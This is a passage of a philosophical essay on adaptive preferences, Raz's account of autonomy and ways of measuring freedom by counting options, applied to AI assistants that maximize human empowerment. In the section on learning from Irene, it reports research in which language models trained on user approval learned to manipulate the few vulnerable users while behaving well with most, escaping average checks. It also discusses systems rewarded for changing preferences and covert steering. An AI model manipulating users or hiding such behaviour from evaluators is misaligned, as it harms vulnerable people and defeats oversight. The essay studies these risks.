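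For Nussbaum, the difference is what each has given up. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) argues that some things people want are more central to human life than others, and that some existing preferences are bad bases for public policy. She acknowledges that her approach conflicts with what many men want for women and what many women seem to want for themselves. She reduces this conflict by asking governments to secure capabilities, which people can leave unused, but admits that even her idea of choice requires more critical reasoning than many people practise. Critics have accused her list of central capabilities of paternalism.

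If we look only at content, we may miss differences between people who prefer the same thing. A nun who fasts and a woman who has got used to hunger both go without food, and only one of them seems to have a problem with her preferences. Serene Khader, in *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), combined the two approaches. Her definition of what she calls inappropriately adaptive preferences has three parts:

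1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, which includes things like health and safety.
2. She formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. She might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

The third part makes the label a hypothesis about a person, which someone can test by talking to her and improving her circumstances. It also excludes the nun, if she would stay just as devout after eating well and reflecting at length. Khader still needs an account of basic flourishing that people in different cultures could accept. She thinks one is possible if it stays vague and minimal, but a vague account will leave many cases undecided.

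Suppose Irene's husband has kept the garden door locked for twenty years, and she no longer wants to go out. If her wish faded without her noticing, Elster would call her preference adaptive. If she decided that she would never get out and should take up embroidery instead, he would call it character planning. Nussbaum would say that in either case Irene lacks a central capability, because she cannot move about freely. Khader would ask whether her health is suffering and whether a few afternoons outdoors might change her mind.

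Her husband has no defence under any of these accounts. Even if Irene chose embroidery with perfect clarity, she chose it because he had locked the door. The accounts matter more for what an assistant should do after unlocking the door, because they give different reasons for doubting Irene when she says she would rather stay in.

### Who gets to say that a preference is adaptive

Calling someone's preference adaptive implies that she doesn't know what is good for her. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes objected to philosophers who use the idea to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are. If we reply that they have merely adapted, we assume that disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would let us dismiss a gay man in a hostile town who says he doesn't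 want to be straight.

The fable suggests another reason to be careful. The fox had not tasted the grapes he called sour, but someone who became disabled at thirty has lived both with and without a disability. Most people who doubt her have lived only without one, so she is better placed than they are to judge which life is worth having.

The label can also insult poor women by suggesting that they don't understand their own situation. A woman who eats last at every meal may believe that she needs less food than her brothers, or she may eat last because she knows that complaining would get her thrown out. Khader argues that many apparently adaptive preferences are sensible bargains of the second kind, and that a preference at odds with a person's flourishing does not show that she lacks autonomy. Sen's distinction between agency and well-being also helps here, because a mother who puts her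 family first may be acting on a value she holds and still be underfed as a result.

Two later proposals try to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without insulting the people who have them. Rosa Terlazzo, in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), sets conditions on the options a person has, but not on which of them she may choose. Jessica Begon, in *What Are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to what is good for a person from those that are an unreliable guide to what others owe her. Saying that a preference is unreliable in the first way would criticize her judgement, but saying it is unreliable in the second way need not. For example, a wheelchair user who is content to stay at home may know exactly how good her life is, yet her contentment doesn't entitle the bus company to do without a ramp.

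Begon (2013) also changes what the person is owed. *Policy without Paternalism* criticizes Nussbaum for treating capabilities as opportunities to achieve particular functionings, and treats them instead as opportunities to control certain areas of one's life. On this view, an asexual person who can decide for herself what part sex plays in her life lacks nothing in that respect, and nobody has to explain her lack of interest. The view handles voluntary slavery, another of Begon's cases, less well, because a person who sells herself exercises control once and then has none.

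Begon's distinction seems to answer much of the objection, though somebody still has to work out what people are owed. It also explains the appeal of an assistant that adds options without asking what people want. Such an assistant could unlock Irene's door without telling her, or even believing, that anything is wrong with her preferences.

### Learning from someone who has given up

An assistant that infers wants from behaviour can go wrong about Irene in two ways. Suppose it starts by thinking that she is as likely as not to want the garden, and then watches her leave the door alone for a month. It assumes that she knows the door is open, that she would have tried it with 90 per cent probability if she wanted to go out, and that otherwise she would never have tried it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the garden falls to

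0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09.

If she believes the door is locked, she would have left it alone whatever she wanted. Her behaviour is then no evidence of what she wants, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

Engineers can in principle correct this mistake by giving the assistant a better model of what Irene believes, but that won't correct the second one. If she has really stopped wanting to go out, the figure of 9 per cent is about right, or even a little high. The assistant has inferred her preference correctly, so it would leave her where she is. Asking her won't help either, because she will say that she is happy indoors.

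The assistant may also change what she wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues mathematically modeled a person whose preferences shift over time, partly in response to an AI system's actions. They showed that several standard training methods can reward the system for changing those preferences. They also compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and found that each either permitted some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be very useful.

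Irene's case shows why the choice is hard. The assistant has no reason to unlock the door if it serves the preferences she has today, but it should if it serves those she would have after a summer outdoors. But an assistant that gets credit for satisfying her later preferences could also spend the summer talking her out of wanting the upstairs rooms.

A later experiment by Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), suggests that such influence can arise without a designer intending it. They trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users to get it. When only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with most of the others. Real people may be easier or harder to influence than simulated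 ones, but a company that checked average conversations could miss the problem, and someone as isolated as Irene might well be one of the users affected.

### The door Irene never tries

Adaptation distorts both behaviour and stated wishes, so an obvious remedy is to value options whether or not anyone wants them. The three measures differ in how far they do this. Suppose Irene can be in the house or in the garden, these are the only two possible goals, and delay doesn't matter. The exponent in goal-attainment power is 2, as before.

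| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot has unlocked it, but she thinks it is still locked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She knows it is open and has no wish to go out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She knows it is open, but even if she wanted to go she would turn back half the time | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| She knows it is open and goes out half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

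Empowerment rises by one bit as soon as the robot turns the key. The calculation assumes the best possible use of Irene's actions, so her twenty years of not trying the door don't affect the result. In this respect the remedy works, and better than anything based on satisfaction.

Irene's effective empowerment stays at zero until she changes her habits. If she went out one day in a hundred, it would be 0.08 bits. Suppose the robot must choose between unlocking the door and repairing a lamp. With the lamp working, Irene would read on half of her evenings and embroider on the others, so repairing it adds 1 bit an evening, while unlocking the door adds nothing. A robot that maximizes effective empowerment therefore helps with the pursuits she kept up behind the locked door and neglects going out, which she gave up.

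*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this dependence on present behaviour as an advantage, because it lets the assistant help people reach the states they want instead of every possible state. That justifies ignoring a panel of ten small lights that Irene never touches. But she never touches the garden door either, so the assistant can't distinguish the two from her behaviour. The paper's guarantee about average reward assumes evenly spread aims, so it doesn't apply to Irene, whose aims have shrunk to those inside the house.

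A defender could point out that effective empowerment includes the future, so a robot that expected Irene to start going out would have a reason to unlock the door now. But the discount makes this reason weak. Suppose that after 180 days she would start going out on half of all days, and that each day counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before. The door is then worth 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 0.16 times as much as an equally useful option she would take up at once. The robot would also have to base its expectation on something other than her past, such as the experience of other people whose doors had opened.

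### Options a person cannot picture

Empowerment is wrong in the opposite way in the second row of the table. A robot that unlocks the door at night without telling Irene gets the same score as one that tells her, although only the second has helped her. Goal-attainment power is better here, because it stays at zero until she finds out. But a robot that has only observed Irene when she doesn't want to go out has little basis for predicting what she would do if she wanted to.

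Fear can matter as much as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a woman who lives near a polling station still lacks the real freedom to vote if she risks violence by voting. If Irene's husband would hit her for going into the garden, her capability has hardly grown, but her empowerment has, because going into the garden and being beaten afterwards is still a different outcome from staying in the house.

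The case is less clear if she knows the door is open, has nothing to fear, and still can't picture herself outside. On the usual definition she has the capability, because she could go if she chose to. But to choose that, she has to see the garden as somewhere she herself might go. Two studies that Sen cites suggest how much this can matter. Zarina Bhatty interviewed women in Allahabad who worked in the industry making beedis, a crude kind of cigarette. Most said their families treated them better because they earned money, and a majority had more to spend and more say in how to spend it. Maria Mies studied lace makers in Narsapur whose products sold on the world market. They worked at home, and employers recruited them as housewives with time to spare. They did not see what they did as real work, so they could not bargain for a just wage.

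Both groups had the option of earning, but only the first group seem to have come to think of themselves as earners. The comparison covers two trades in two places, and women who already felt entitled to a say may have been more likely to take recognized work. It still gives some reason to doubt that opening an option is always enough.

Besides unlocking the door, an assistant could tell Irene what is growing outside or suggest that she ask a neighbour to walk round with her. But these are attempts to change what she wants, and Carroll and colleagues showed how badly a system can go wrong when it has a reason to do so. Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests that the assistant should use only means that would still work if Irene knew what it was doing and why. It can say that the door is open and that it wonders whether she lost interest in going out because she couldn't. It shouldn't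 turn down the heating in the sitting room to drive her out. Khader would add that Irene may listen to all this and keep her preference.

If the assistant can leave the door open without giving anything up, it should do so even then. The difficulty returns when help is scarce, because the assistant can't provide all the thousands of things that Irene has never tried and doesn't want, or spend every breakfast describing them. It again needs some view of what people have reason to value in order to start with the garden instead of the ten lights. It can hold that view tentatively and let her correct it. It might leave the door unlocked for a summer and ask her again in September.

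## From 1986: Raz's adequate range of valuable options

Unlocking the garden door gives Irene one more option. To support her autonomy, an assistant also has to work out how many more she needs, and of what kind. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, gave an influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He wrote that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life", which requires an adequate range of options rather than as many as possible.

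Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out Raz's three conditions for autonomy. A person must have certain mental abilities, such as reasoning and planning, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Independence is a separate condition because a manipulator can leave all of someone's options open and still run her life. For Raz, these conditions matter only because people can use them to lead autonomous lives. His ideal is therefore an exercise concept in Charles Taylor's sense, although much of his theory concerns the opportunities it requires.

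### The pit and the island

Raz uses two imaginary cases to explain what an adequate range is. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will never get out. He has enough to eat, and he can decide when to eat, when to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions are momentous, but she can't think about anything except staying alive.

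Neither of them is autonomous, because all his choices are trivial and all of hers are about survival. Raz thinks people need large choices, such as whom to befriend and what work to do, and small ones, such as when to comb their hair. He also thinks a person's options are inadequate if all but one would probably end the life she has, even if she would survive. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless she obeys, her options are inadequate, although she might go on to live well without the piano.

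Empowerment does not separate these cases well. The man's three decisions give him 2³ = 8 possible afternoons, or 3 bits, as many as someone choosing among eight careers. Suppose the woman can run in eight directions, and only one leads away from the animal. If the state of the world includes only whether she is alive, she has 1 bit. If it also includes where the animal catches her, she too has 3 bits, because the seven places where she could be caught count as separate outcomes, along with escape.

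A designer could improve the measure by having the robot count only the effects that choices have further ahead. Whether the man scratched his ear today will make no difference in a year, while a choice of career will still make a large one. But a robot that looked only at effects a year ahead would ignore the small daily choices that Raz also thinks people need.

### Different kinds of option

Raz points out that choosing among hundreds of identical houses in identical surroundings is hardly a choice compared with choosing between a flat in town and a house in a suburb. Yet a buyer gets log₂ 256 = 8 bits from choosing among 256 such houses and only 1 bit from choosing between the flat and the suburban house. As with the two routes to the same room, somebody has to judge which differences matter.

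Raz bases his own test of variety on people's innate drives to move about, use their senses, exercise their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. Their options should let them exercise all the capacities behind these drives over a lifetime, or leave any of them undeveloped. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, objects that the Old Order Amish would pass this test, although he thinks their community plainly doesn't offer enough choice for autonomy. He admits that a longer list of drives might deal with this. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the drives take different forms in different people, so a range that is adequate for one person may not be adequate for another. Hugo may need a choir, for example, while his neighbour needs a football team.

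Many of these options exist only because other people keep up a practice. Someone can design buildings regularly without being an architect, because that requires a profession that recognizes her as one. Similarly, living with someone is not the same as being married to them. This limits what an assistant can do alone. It can drive Hugo to choir practice, but it can't give him the option of singing in a choir if nobody else turns up. If it made singing at home with a machine so pleasant that the other members stopped coming, each of them would gain that option but lose the choir, which none of them could restore alone.

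### Why the options have to be good ones

Raz also explains why the freedom to worship should count for more than the freedom to be cruel to animals. He holds that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." A person who chooses cruelty may be fully autonomous, but her autonomy doesn't make the choice any better. If anything, we think worse of someone who freely does wrong than of someone pushed into it. Raz concludes that a person needs only morally acceptable options to be autonomous, and loses nothing of value when the others are removed.

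This is a form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of life are better than others and that institutions may act on this. But Raz does not think there is one best life. A nurse and a mountaineer pursue different goods, no common scale ranks them, and nobody could fully realize both. So people still have plenty to choose between even after the bad options are removed.

Thomas Hurka offered a different account of autonomy's value in *Perfectionism* (1993). Someone who chooses one of ten careers makes one thing happen and prevents nine others, while someone who has only that career open to her prevents nothing by taking it. Hurka thinks the first person's choice makes her more widely active and effective, and that this is good in itself. On his account even a bad option can be worth having, because turning it down is something a person does. For example, a student who could have cheated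 in an exam and didn't has an achievement that a closely watched student lacks.

Hurka's account comes closer than Raz's to supporting an assistant that counts options. This may be a problem for the account, since it would credit a woman who picks one of 1,024 patterns of light with preventing 1,023 others. A defender could reply that preventing trivial things is a trivial achievement, but then the options would again have to be weighted rather than just counted.

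*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), a chapter in a collection on Raz's work, finds it too strong to say that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options don't matter to autonomy. Wall gives a reason to agree, using Bernard Williams's version of the life of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but Gauguin has put so much of himself into painting that he may need the option of leaving in order to live on his own terms. Having that option may contribute to his autonomy even though nobody owes him the chance to wrong his family.

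This seems right, but it changes less in practice than one might expect. As Wall says, people always have opportunities to choose badly, so nobody needs to make a special effort to supply them. An assistant can follow Raz in not spending time on worthless options and still follow Hurka in not removing those a person already has.

### Who decides what is good

Raz allowed governments to support good options and discourage bad ones. Jeremy Waldron, in *Autonomy and Perfectionism in Raz's Morality of Freedom* (1989), objected that taxes and subsidies interfere with how people decide. If the government taxes gambling because it thinks gambling is worthless, a man who quits to save money is responding to a tax meant to steer him, not to gambling's lack of worth.

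Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), added that such policies are paternalistic because they treat adults as unable to run their own lives well. He also accused Raz of inconsistency. Raz opposed using coercion to stop immoral but harmless pursuits. If autonomy has no value in such pursuits, it isn't clear what the coercion would damage.

Raz answers that coercion is indiscriminate, since prison keeps people from good pursuits as well as bad ones, and that it can insult people by treating them as if they were not autonomous. This answer works well for prison, but a £20 fine takes away very few good options, so the objection to small penalties has to rest on the insult. But Burra reports that Raz thinks coercion by an ideal liberal state committed to autonomy would not be insulting. In *One Cheer for Autonomy-centered Perfectionism*, Kramer defends Raz against the charge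 of inconsistency, though at arm's length, in the words of his subtitle. I think the charge still has some force where the penalty is small.

The charge of paternalism is easier to answer. A council may subsidize a choir because a choir needs twenty singers and a hall, not because the council doubts anyone's judgement. People who would rather gamble may still object to paying for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a liberal objection of this kind, that the state would be spending resources people might have used differently if left to themselves.

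When an assistant works for one person, nobody else pays in this way, but Waldron's worry becomes more serious. Hugo can read about a tax on gambling in the newspaper, but he may never learn that his assistant loads the casino's website more slowly than the choir's. The assistant can openly look for a choir for Hugo without slowing down the casino's website, which would make an existing option worse in order to steer him.

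### Options that harm people who decline them

The extra options discussed so far have at worst been useless, but Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that an extra option can leave a person worse off, in some of his cases even if she never takes it.

One reason a new option can leave a person worse off is that other people react to what she can do. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to give in can protect someone from threats. A robber gains nothing by threatening a night cashier who can't open the safe. If the manager gives the cashier the combination, he may be in danger every night, even if he never uses it.

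Another reason is that people have to answer for options they turn down. Before prenatal tests for genetic conditions existed, nobody could ask parents why they hadn't taken one. Now parents who decline may face disapproval or blame themselves.

David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die* (1992), explained why refusing an option doesn't always restore the situation before it was offered. If you invite me to dinner, I can accept or refuse, but I can no longer be absent without having refused. I may be glad to accept and still wish you hadn't asked. Velleman was discussing whether terminally ill patients should have a right to help in dying. A patient who has that option and goes on living has chosen to do so, and may feel that her family expects her to justify it.

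Before the dinner invitation, the guest's evening has one possible outcome, in which she is at home and has refused nobody. After it, she can be at the dinner, or at home having refused. If the state of the world includes whether she has refused, her empowerment rises from log₂ 1 = 0 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even though she can no longer be at home without having refused anyone.

Assistants could easily do this sort of harm. If Hugo's assistant can draft a good reply to any message at midnight, his employer may start to ask why he didn't send one. If Irene's assistant can move all her savings on a spoken command, her husband has a reason to force her to give it. She might be safer if large transfers took three days and needed her sister's agreement.

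These cases are consistent with the claim that more freedom is better, other things being equal, because in each case the new option also changes how robbers, employers or relatives behave. But such changes are common, so an assistant can't rely on that claim to conclude that a particular new option is harmless. A robot that predicts how people will react could allow for some of these changes. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to withhold a means of self-harm unless it believes that the person will most probably not use it to harm herself, since harm would reduce her power later. Such a robot would find it harder to detect the burden of having to refuse, because the guest who stays at home has lost no power to attain goals that she is likely to have.

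### Nineteen items on a menu

A person's goal-attainment power can fall as a menu grows, and Heitzig and Potham derive the number of items, k, at which it is greatest. In their model the item she wants has a weight of e^β and every other item has a weight of 1, and she picks each item with a probability in proportion to its weight. The number β measures how accurately she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows her mistakes become rarer. The probability that she gets what she wants is therefore

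C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Each item is one possible goal, so there are k goals with the same value of C. Ignoring delay, her power is

I = log₂(k · C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

A longer menu increases the first term, because there are more goals she might attain, but it also increases the amount subtracted at the end, because she makes more mistakes. Power is greatest where one more item would change both by the same amount. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

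1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and hence k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 20.1 − 1 items, or about 19.

| Items on the menu | Chance that she gets what she wants | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

The result agrees with common sense that a menu can be too long, though psychologists who study "choice overload" have had mixed results in trying to establish this. But she gets the wrong item from the best menu nearly half the time. With ζ = 2, substituting the best k into the formula for C gives a probability of success just above one half for any reasonably accurate chooser, not only at β = 3, because the best menu is longer for a more careful person. The result depends heavily on ζ, an exponent that Heitzig and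 Potham chose for its formal neatness. With ζ = 3, the best menu has about ten items and she gets what she wants 69 per cent of the time. The model also treats every mistake as a complete failure, whereas someone who orders the wrong soup may enjoy it almost as much.

This limit resembles Raz's adequate range, but it exists only because people make mistakes. The formula contains β and ζ but nothing about what the options are, so the best number is 19 whether people are choosing careers or washing powders. If a good search tool raised β from 3 to 5, the limit would rise to 147, and for someone who never erred there would be no limit. Heitzig and Potham note that their robot would have a reason to prefer situations in which people choose more accurately. Choosing more accurately would not help Raz's Man in the Pit, who already chooses well but has only trivial options, such as when to scratch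 his ear.

### Enough options of each kind

Raz's theory suggests that an assistant should make sure a person has enough options of each important kind, rather than maximize their total number. Suppose Karim has eight pastimes at home and nobody to spend time with. A robot can either find him 56 more pastimes or introduce him to three groups of people, of which he can join one or none. The extra pastimes would give him 64 options, or 6 bits. The introductions would let him combine each of his eight pastimes with any of four choices about company, which gives 32 options, or 5 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would therefore find the pastimes, while one that aims for at least 2 bits in each area would introduce him to the groups, because he already has 3 bits of pastimes and none of company.

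Raz proposed no such figure, and we can't tell from a count of bits whether any of the three groups is worth joining. A designer would also have to say which areas of life matter, because otherwise every choice would count as equally important. The designer wouldn't have to say which choices are best within those areas. Begon (2017) argues for the same approach in politics in *Capabilities for All?*, based on her view of capabilities as control over areas of life.

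Heitzig and Potham mention a different kind of threshold. Instead of maximizing human power, a robot could pursue some other aim, such as helping its user with a task, as long as people's power did not fall below its present level. This would rule out a good deal of damage, but the robot could still leave the Man in the Pit where he is, because doing so would not reduce his power. Raz's threshold depends on what people need to shape their lives, so it would require the robot to get him out if it could.

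Wall doubts that we should aim only for an adequate range of options. If Henry already has an adequate range and we could give him one more option that would really engage him, caring about his autonomy gives us a reason to do so. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that options above the threshold have no value. But a threshold can also set priorities. The robot would then find Karim some company before looking for a ninth pastime, and may still look for the pastime afterwards.

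Wall also argues, more troublingly, that whether a person's options are adequate depends on what she has already done with her life. He calls the options she needs to carry on with the life she has chosen "vital options". Raz himself observed that the longer people have been committed to a project, the less able they are to exchange it for another. Suppose a farmer of sixty can go on farming or retire, which gives him 1 bit of empowerment. An assistant could help keep the farm in business, or it could let the farm fail and train him for three other jobs. Those jobs and retirement would give him four options, or 2 bits, and might be varied enough to pass any general test of adequacy, but he would have lost the option on which he had built his life.

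A ban on closing options doesn't help him, because the market, not the assistant, closes the farm. The assistant has to know that the farm matters more to him than the three jobs together, and it can't know this while it remains goal-agnostic. It could ask him which options he couldn't bear to lose. He can probably answer that more easily than he could say everything he wants, and his behaviour over forty years on the farm is also good evidence.

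## From 1990: can freedom be measured by counting options?

If the farmer's freedom depended only on how many options he had, an assistant wouldn't need to ask which ones he couldn't bear to lose. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) set out three plausible axioms for comparing sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank the sets by the number of options in each, a rule they called "naive".

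### Three axioms and a proof

Write {train, car} for the opportunity set of someone who can travel by train or by car and in no other way. The axioms are:

1. **No choice.** All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. {train} and {car} tie, because neither leaves the traveller anything to choose.
2. **Some choice.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. **Independence.** If we add the same new option to two sets, or remove the same option from both, they rank as they did before.

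Pattanaik and Xu also assume that the ranking is transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B as C, then A offers at least as much as C. For a traveller whose only possible options are train, car and bus, the proof takes four steps:

1. {train} and {car} tie, by the first axiom. Add the bus to both. By independence, {train, bus} and {car, bus} tie.
2. {train} and {bus} also tie. Add the car to both, and {train, car} ties with {bus, car}. All three pairs therefore tie.
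3. {train, car} beats {train}, by the second axiom. Since all single options tie and all pairs tie, every pair beats every single option.
4. Add the bus to {train, car} and to {train}. By independence, {train, car, bus} beats {train, bus}. All pairs tie, so the set of three beats every pair, and with it every single option.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets, so every comparison depends only on the number of options in each set. For example, if there is also a bicycle, {train} and {bicycle} tie, and they still tie after we add the car and the bus to each.

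Because log₂ k increases with k, ranking sets by either gives the same order. Empowerment without noise therefore satisfies all three axioms, and any good reason to reject the axioms is also a reason not to use it as a measure of freedom.

*Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that Pattanaik and Xu regarded their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. By the first axiom, {train} and {blue car} tie. By independence, they still tie when a red car is added to both, so {train, red car} ties with {blue car, red car}. But someone who can choose only the colour of her car seems to have less choice than someone who can also take the train, so Pattanaik and Xu suggested giving up independence.

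Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms one at a time and concluded that a different one, the first, was mainly responsible for the result. Once we agree that a single option offers the same freedom whatever it is, we can do little except count options. If we require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, the one new possibility is a ranking in which all sets tie. If we also drop the half of independence that concerns removing options, the only possible rankings are those that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. This looks a little like Joseph Raz's adequate range, but the limit depends on number alone, so a hundred washing powders would reach it as easily as a hundred careers.

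### The person's own preferences

Amartya Sen objected that the axioms ignore what people think of their options. If we measure freedom by counting options, someone who can choose among three things she finds great, terrific and wonderful is only as free as someone who can choose among three she finds bad, awful and dismal.

Judging a set only by its best option, as standard consumer theory does, would ignore how many options it has. In 1991 Sen proposed a rule that accounts for both number and quality. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if we can pair each option in B with a different option in A that the person likes at least as much. The rule can't rank some pairs of sets. For example, it can't compare a set of one great option with a set of two dismal ones, because the first has too few options and the second has none as good as the great one. Foster reports that when a person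 ranks five options with no ties, the rule gives no answer for about 15 per cent of comparisons.

It doesn't help to treat the unanswered cases as ties. Suppose a graduate could have any of three sets of careers:

| Set | Number of careers | Her rating of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on both number and quality. C beats each of them on number but loses on quality, so it ties with both. But if A ties with C and C ties with B, A shouldn't beat B. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, Nicolas Gravel showed how general this problem is. Combining a criterion of freedom with a person's preferences gives a fully transitive ranking only if the person already prefers one set to another whenever that set offers more freedom by the criterion. Gravel concludes that freedom can then have only instrumental value in the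 ranking.

Giving number and quality fixed weights avoids this problem, but then adding the same option to two sets can reverse their ranking. Suppose we average the number of options and the score of the best one. In an example of Foster's, a set of three options whose best scores 7 gets (3 + 7)/2 = 5, and a set of four whose best scores 5 gets 4.5. If we add an option scoring 8 to both, the first set gets 6 and the second gets 6.5.

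### What a reasonable person might want

In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed measuring freedom by the preferences that a reasonable person might have, whether or not the person concerned has them. Puppe and Xu describe one of Pattanaik and Xu's rules in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. It compares two sets by counting the options in each that some reasonable person would choose from that set, leaving out any that no reasonable person would choose over everything in the other set. This approach has an advantage in cases like Irene's. She lost interest in her garden while her husband kept the door locked, but other people reasonably want to go into gardens, so an open door still adds to her freedom.

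However, the rule can produce circular rankings. Suppose every reasonable person prefers the train to any of three slow buses, but some would most like to drive or cycle. Without the train, each bus would be somebody's first choice.

- The three buses beat {car, bicycle} by three to two.
- {car, bicycle} beats {train} by two to one.
- {train} beats the three buses by one to nil, since nobody would take a bus if there were a train.

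Puppe and Xu use an example with this structure to show that a related rule of their own can also rank sets of options in a circle. A robot that followed either rule could replace the buses with a train, the train with a car and a bicycle, and those with the buses, and count each change as an improvement. Consulting reasonable people also doesn't solve the problem of the two cars if some people prefer red and others blue. Somebody also has to decide which preferences are reasonable, much as Sen needs somebody to judge what people have reason to value.

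### Keeping options open

In 1979 the economist David Kreps offered a simpler reason to value options that one may never take, which is that people don't always know what they will want later. Foster's example is Kamala, who likes Bollywood films and wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. Suppose each mood is equally likely and she must decide which films to have in the house before she knows her mood.

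| Film | Value to her in a dancing mood | Value to her in a fighting mood |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

With only the dancing film, her expected value is (5 − 5)/2 = 0. If she also has the fighting film, she can match the film to her mood, and her expected value rises to (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Adding the third film doesn't change this, because she wouldn't watch it in either mood. Unlike counting, this approach explains why some extra options help and others don't. But it requires listing the tastes she may turn out to have and assigning each a probability.

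Foster shows that if we know exactly what someone will want, only the best option in a set matters. At the other extreme, if every possible order of preference is equally likely and we score an option by the number of options it equals or beats, ranking sets by expected score is the same as ranking them by how many options they contain. So counting makes sense as a policy for someone who has no idea what another person will want.

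A goal-agnostic assistant puts itself in nearly that position on purpose. This has some justification when it is trying to protect a child's prospects forty years from now. It has much less when Kamala is choosing a film for tonight, because the assistant could learn within a few weeks that she never picks the third one.

### Variety

Other writers left preferences out and tried to measure how different the options are. Marlies Ahlert proposed ranking sets of options by the range they span. Van Hees objects that people who may express only the most extreme political opinions would then have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express moderate ones. Gravel and Bervoets (2004), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, needed only judgements about which pairs of options differ more than others. One of their two rules compares sets by their most dissimilar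 pair, so it faces the same objection. Pattanaik and Xu later grouped similar options together and counted the groups. But when all the options are dissimilar, their method just counts options, so a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Van Hees himself tried to repair the independence axiom. When two sets tie and we add the same option to both, the set farther from the new option should then rank higher. If one set already ranks higher, and is at least as far from the new option as the other set is, it should still rank higher after the addition. This sounds right, but it requires a definition of the distance between an option and a whole set. Suppose we use the distance to the set's nearest member, and the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks.

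1. {1} and {4} tie, since neither offers a choice.
2. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks from {1} and one week from {4}, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}.
3. Add the two-week holiday to both. It is one week from the nearest member of each, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
4. Go back to {1} and {4}, and add the two-week holiday first. It is further from {4}, so {2, 4} beats {1, 2}.
5. Add the three-week holiday. It is one week from the nearest member of each, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts step 3.

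Using the furthest member, or a mixture of the nearest and the furthest, leads to similar contradictions. Averages and sums of distances conflict with another reasonable demand, that a near-copy of an existing option should not add more freedom than something clearly different. These results don't rule out measuring variety. Van Hees points out that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu use the distance to the nearest member without contradiction because they adopt a weaker independence axiom.

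More recent proposals differ in what they measure. In *A value-free, diversity-sensitive measure of freedom* (2025), Nicolas Côté proposes a measure that depends on how diverse the options are, but not on how valuable they are. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, seek a compromise between the diversity of a capability set and the person's own preferences. Gravel, Savaglio and Vannucci (2025), in *On a diversity ranking of choice profiles*, compare the choices that different people actually make, scoring each choice by how many of the others it differs from. If we add up these scores, four people who all take up chess score 0, and four who each take up a different hobby score 4 × 3 = 12. But they would also score 12 if an official had assigned the hobbies, so the total alone is not evidence of freedom.

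Empowerment can reflect the similarity of options because its formula allows for noise. Suppose an observer always recognizes a train but mistakes one car for the other, red for blue or blue for red, two times in five. The channel capacity of {train, red car} is then 1 bit, and that of {blue car, red car} is only 0.03. Pattanaik and Xu wanted this ranking, and it violates independence, as they suggested. But a difference that the observer misses may matter a great deal to the person, as when letters accepting and refusing a job look alike in their envelopes. Also, if the robot calculated empowerment using a better camera, the car owner's score would rise by almost a bit, although nothing had changed for her.

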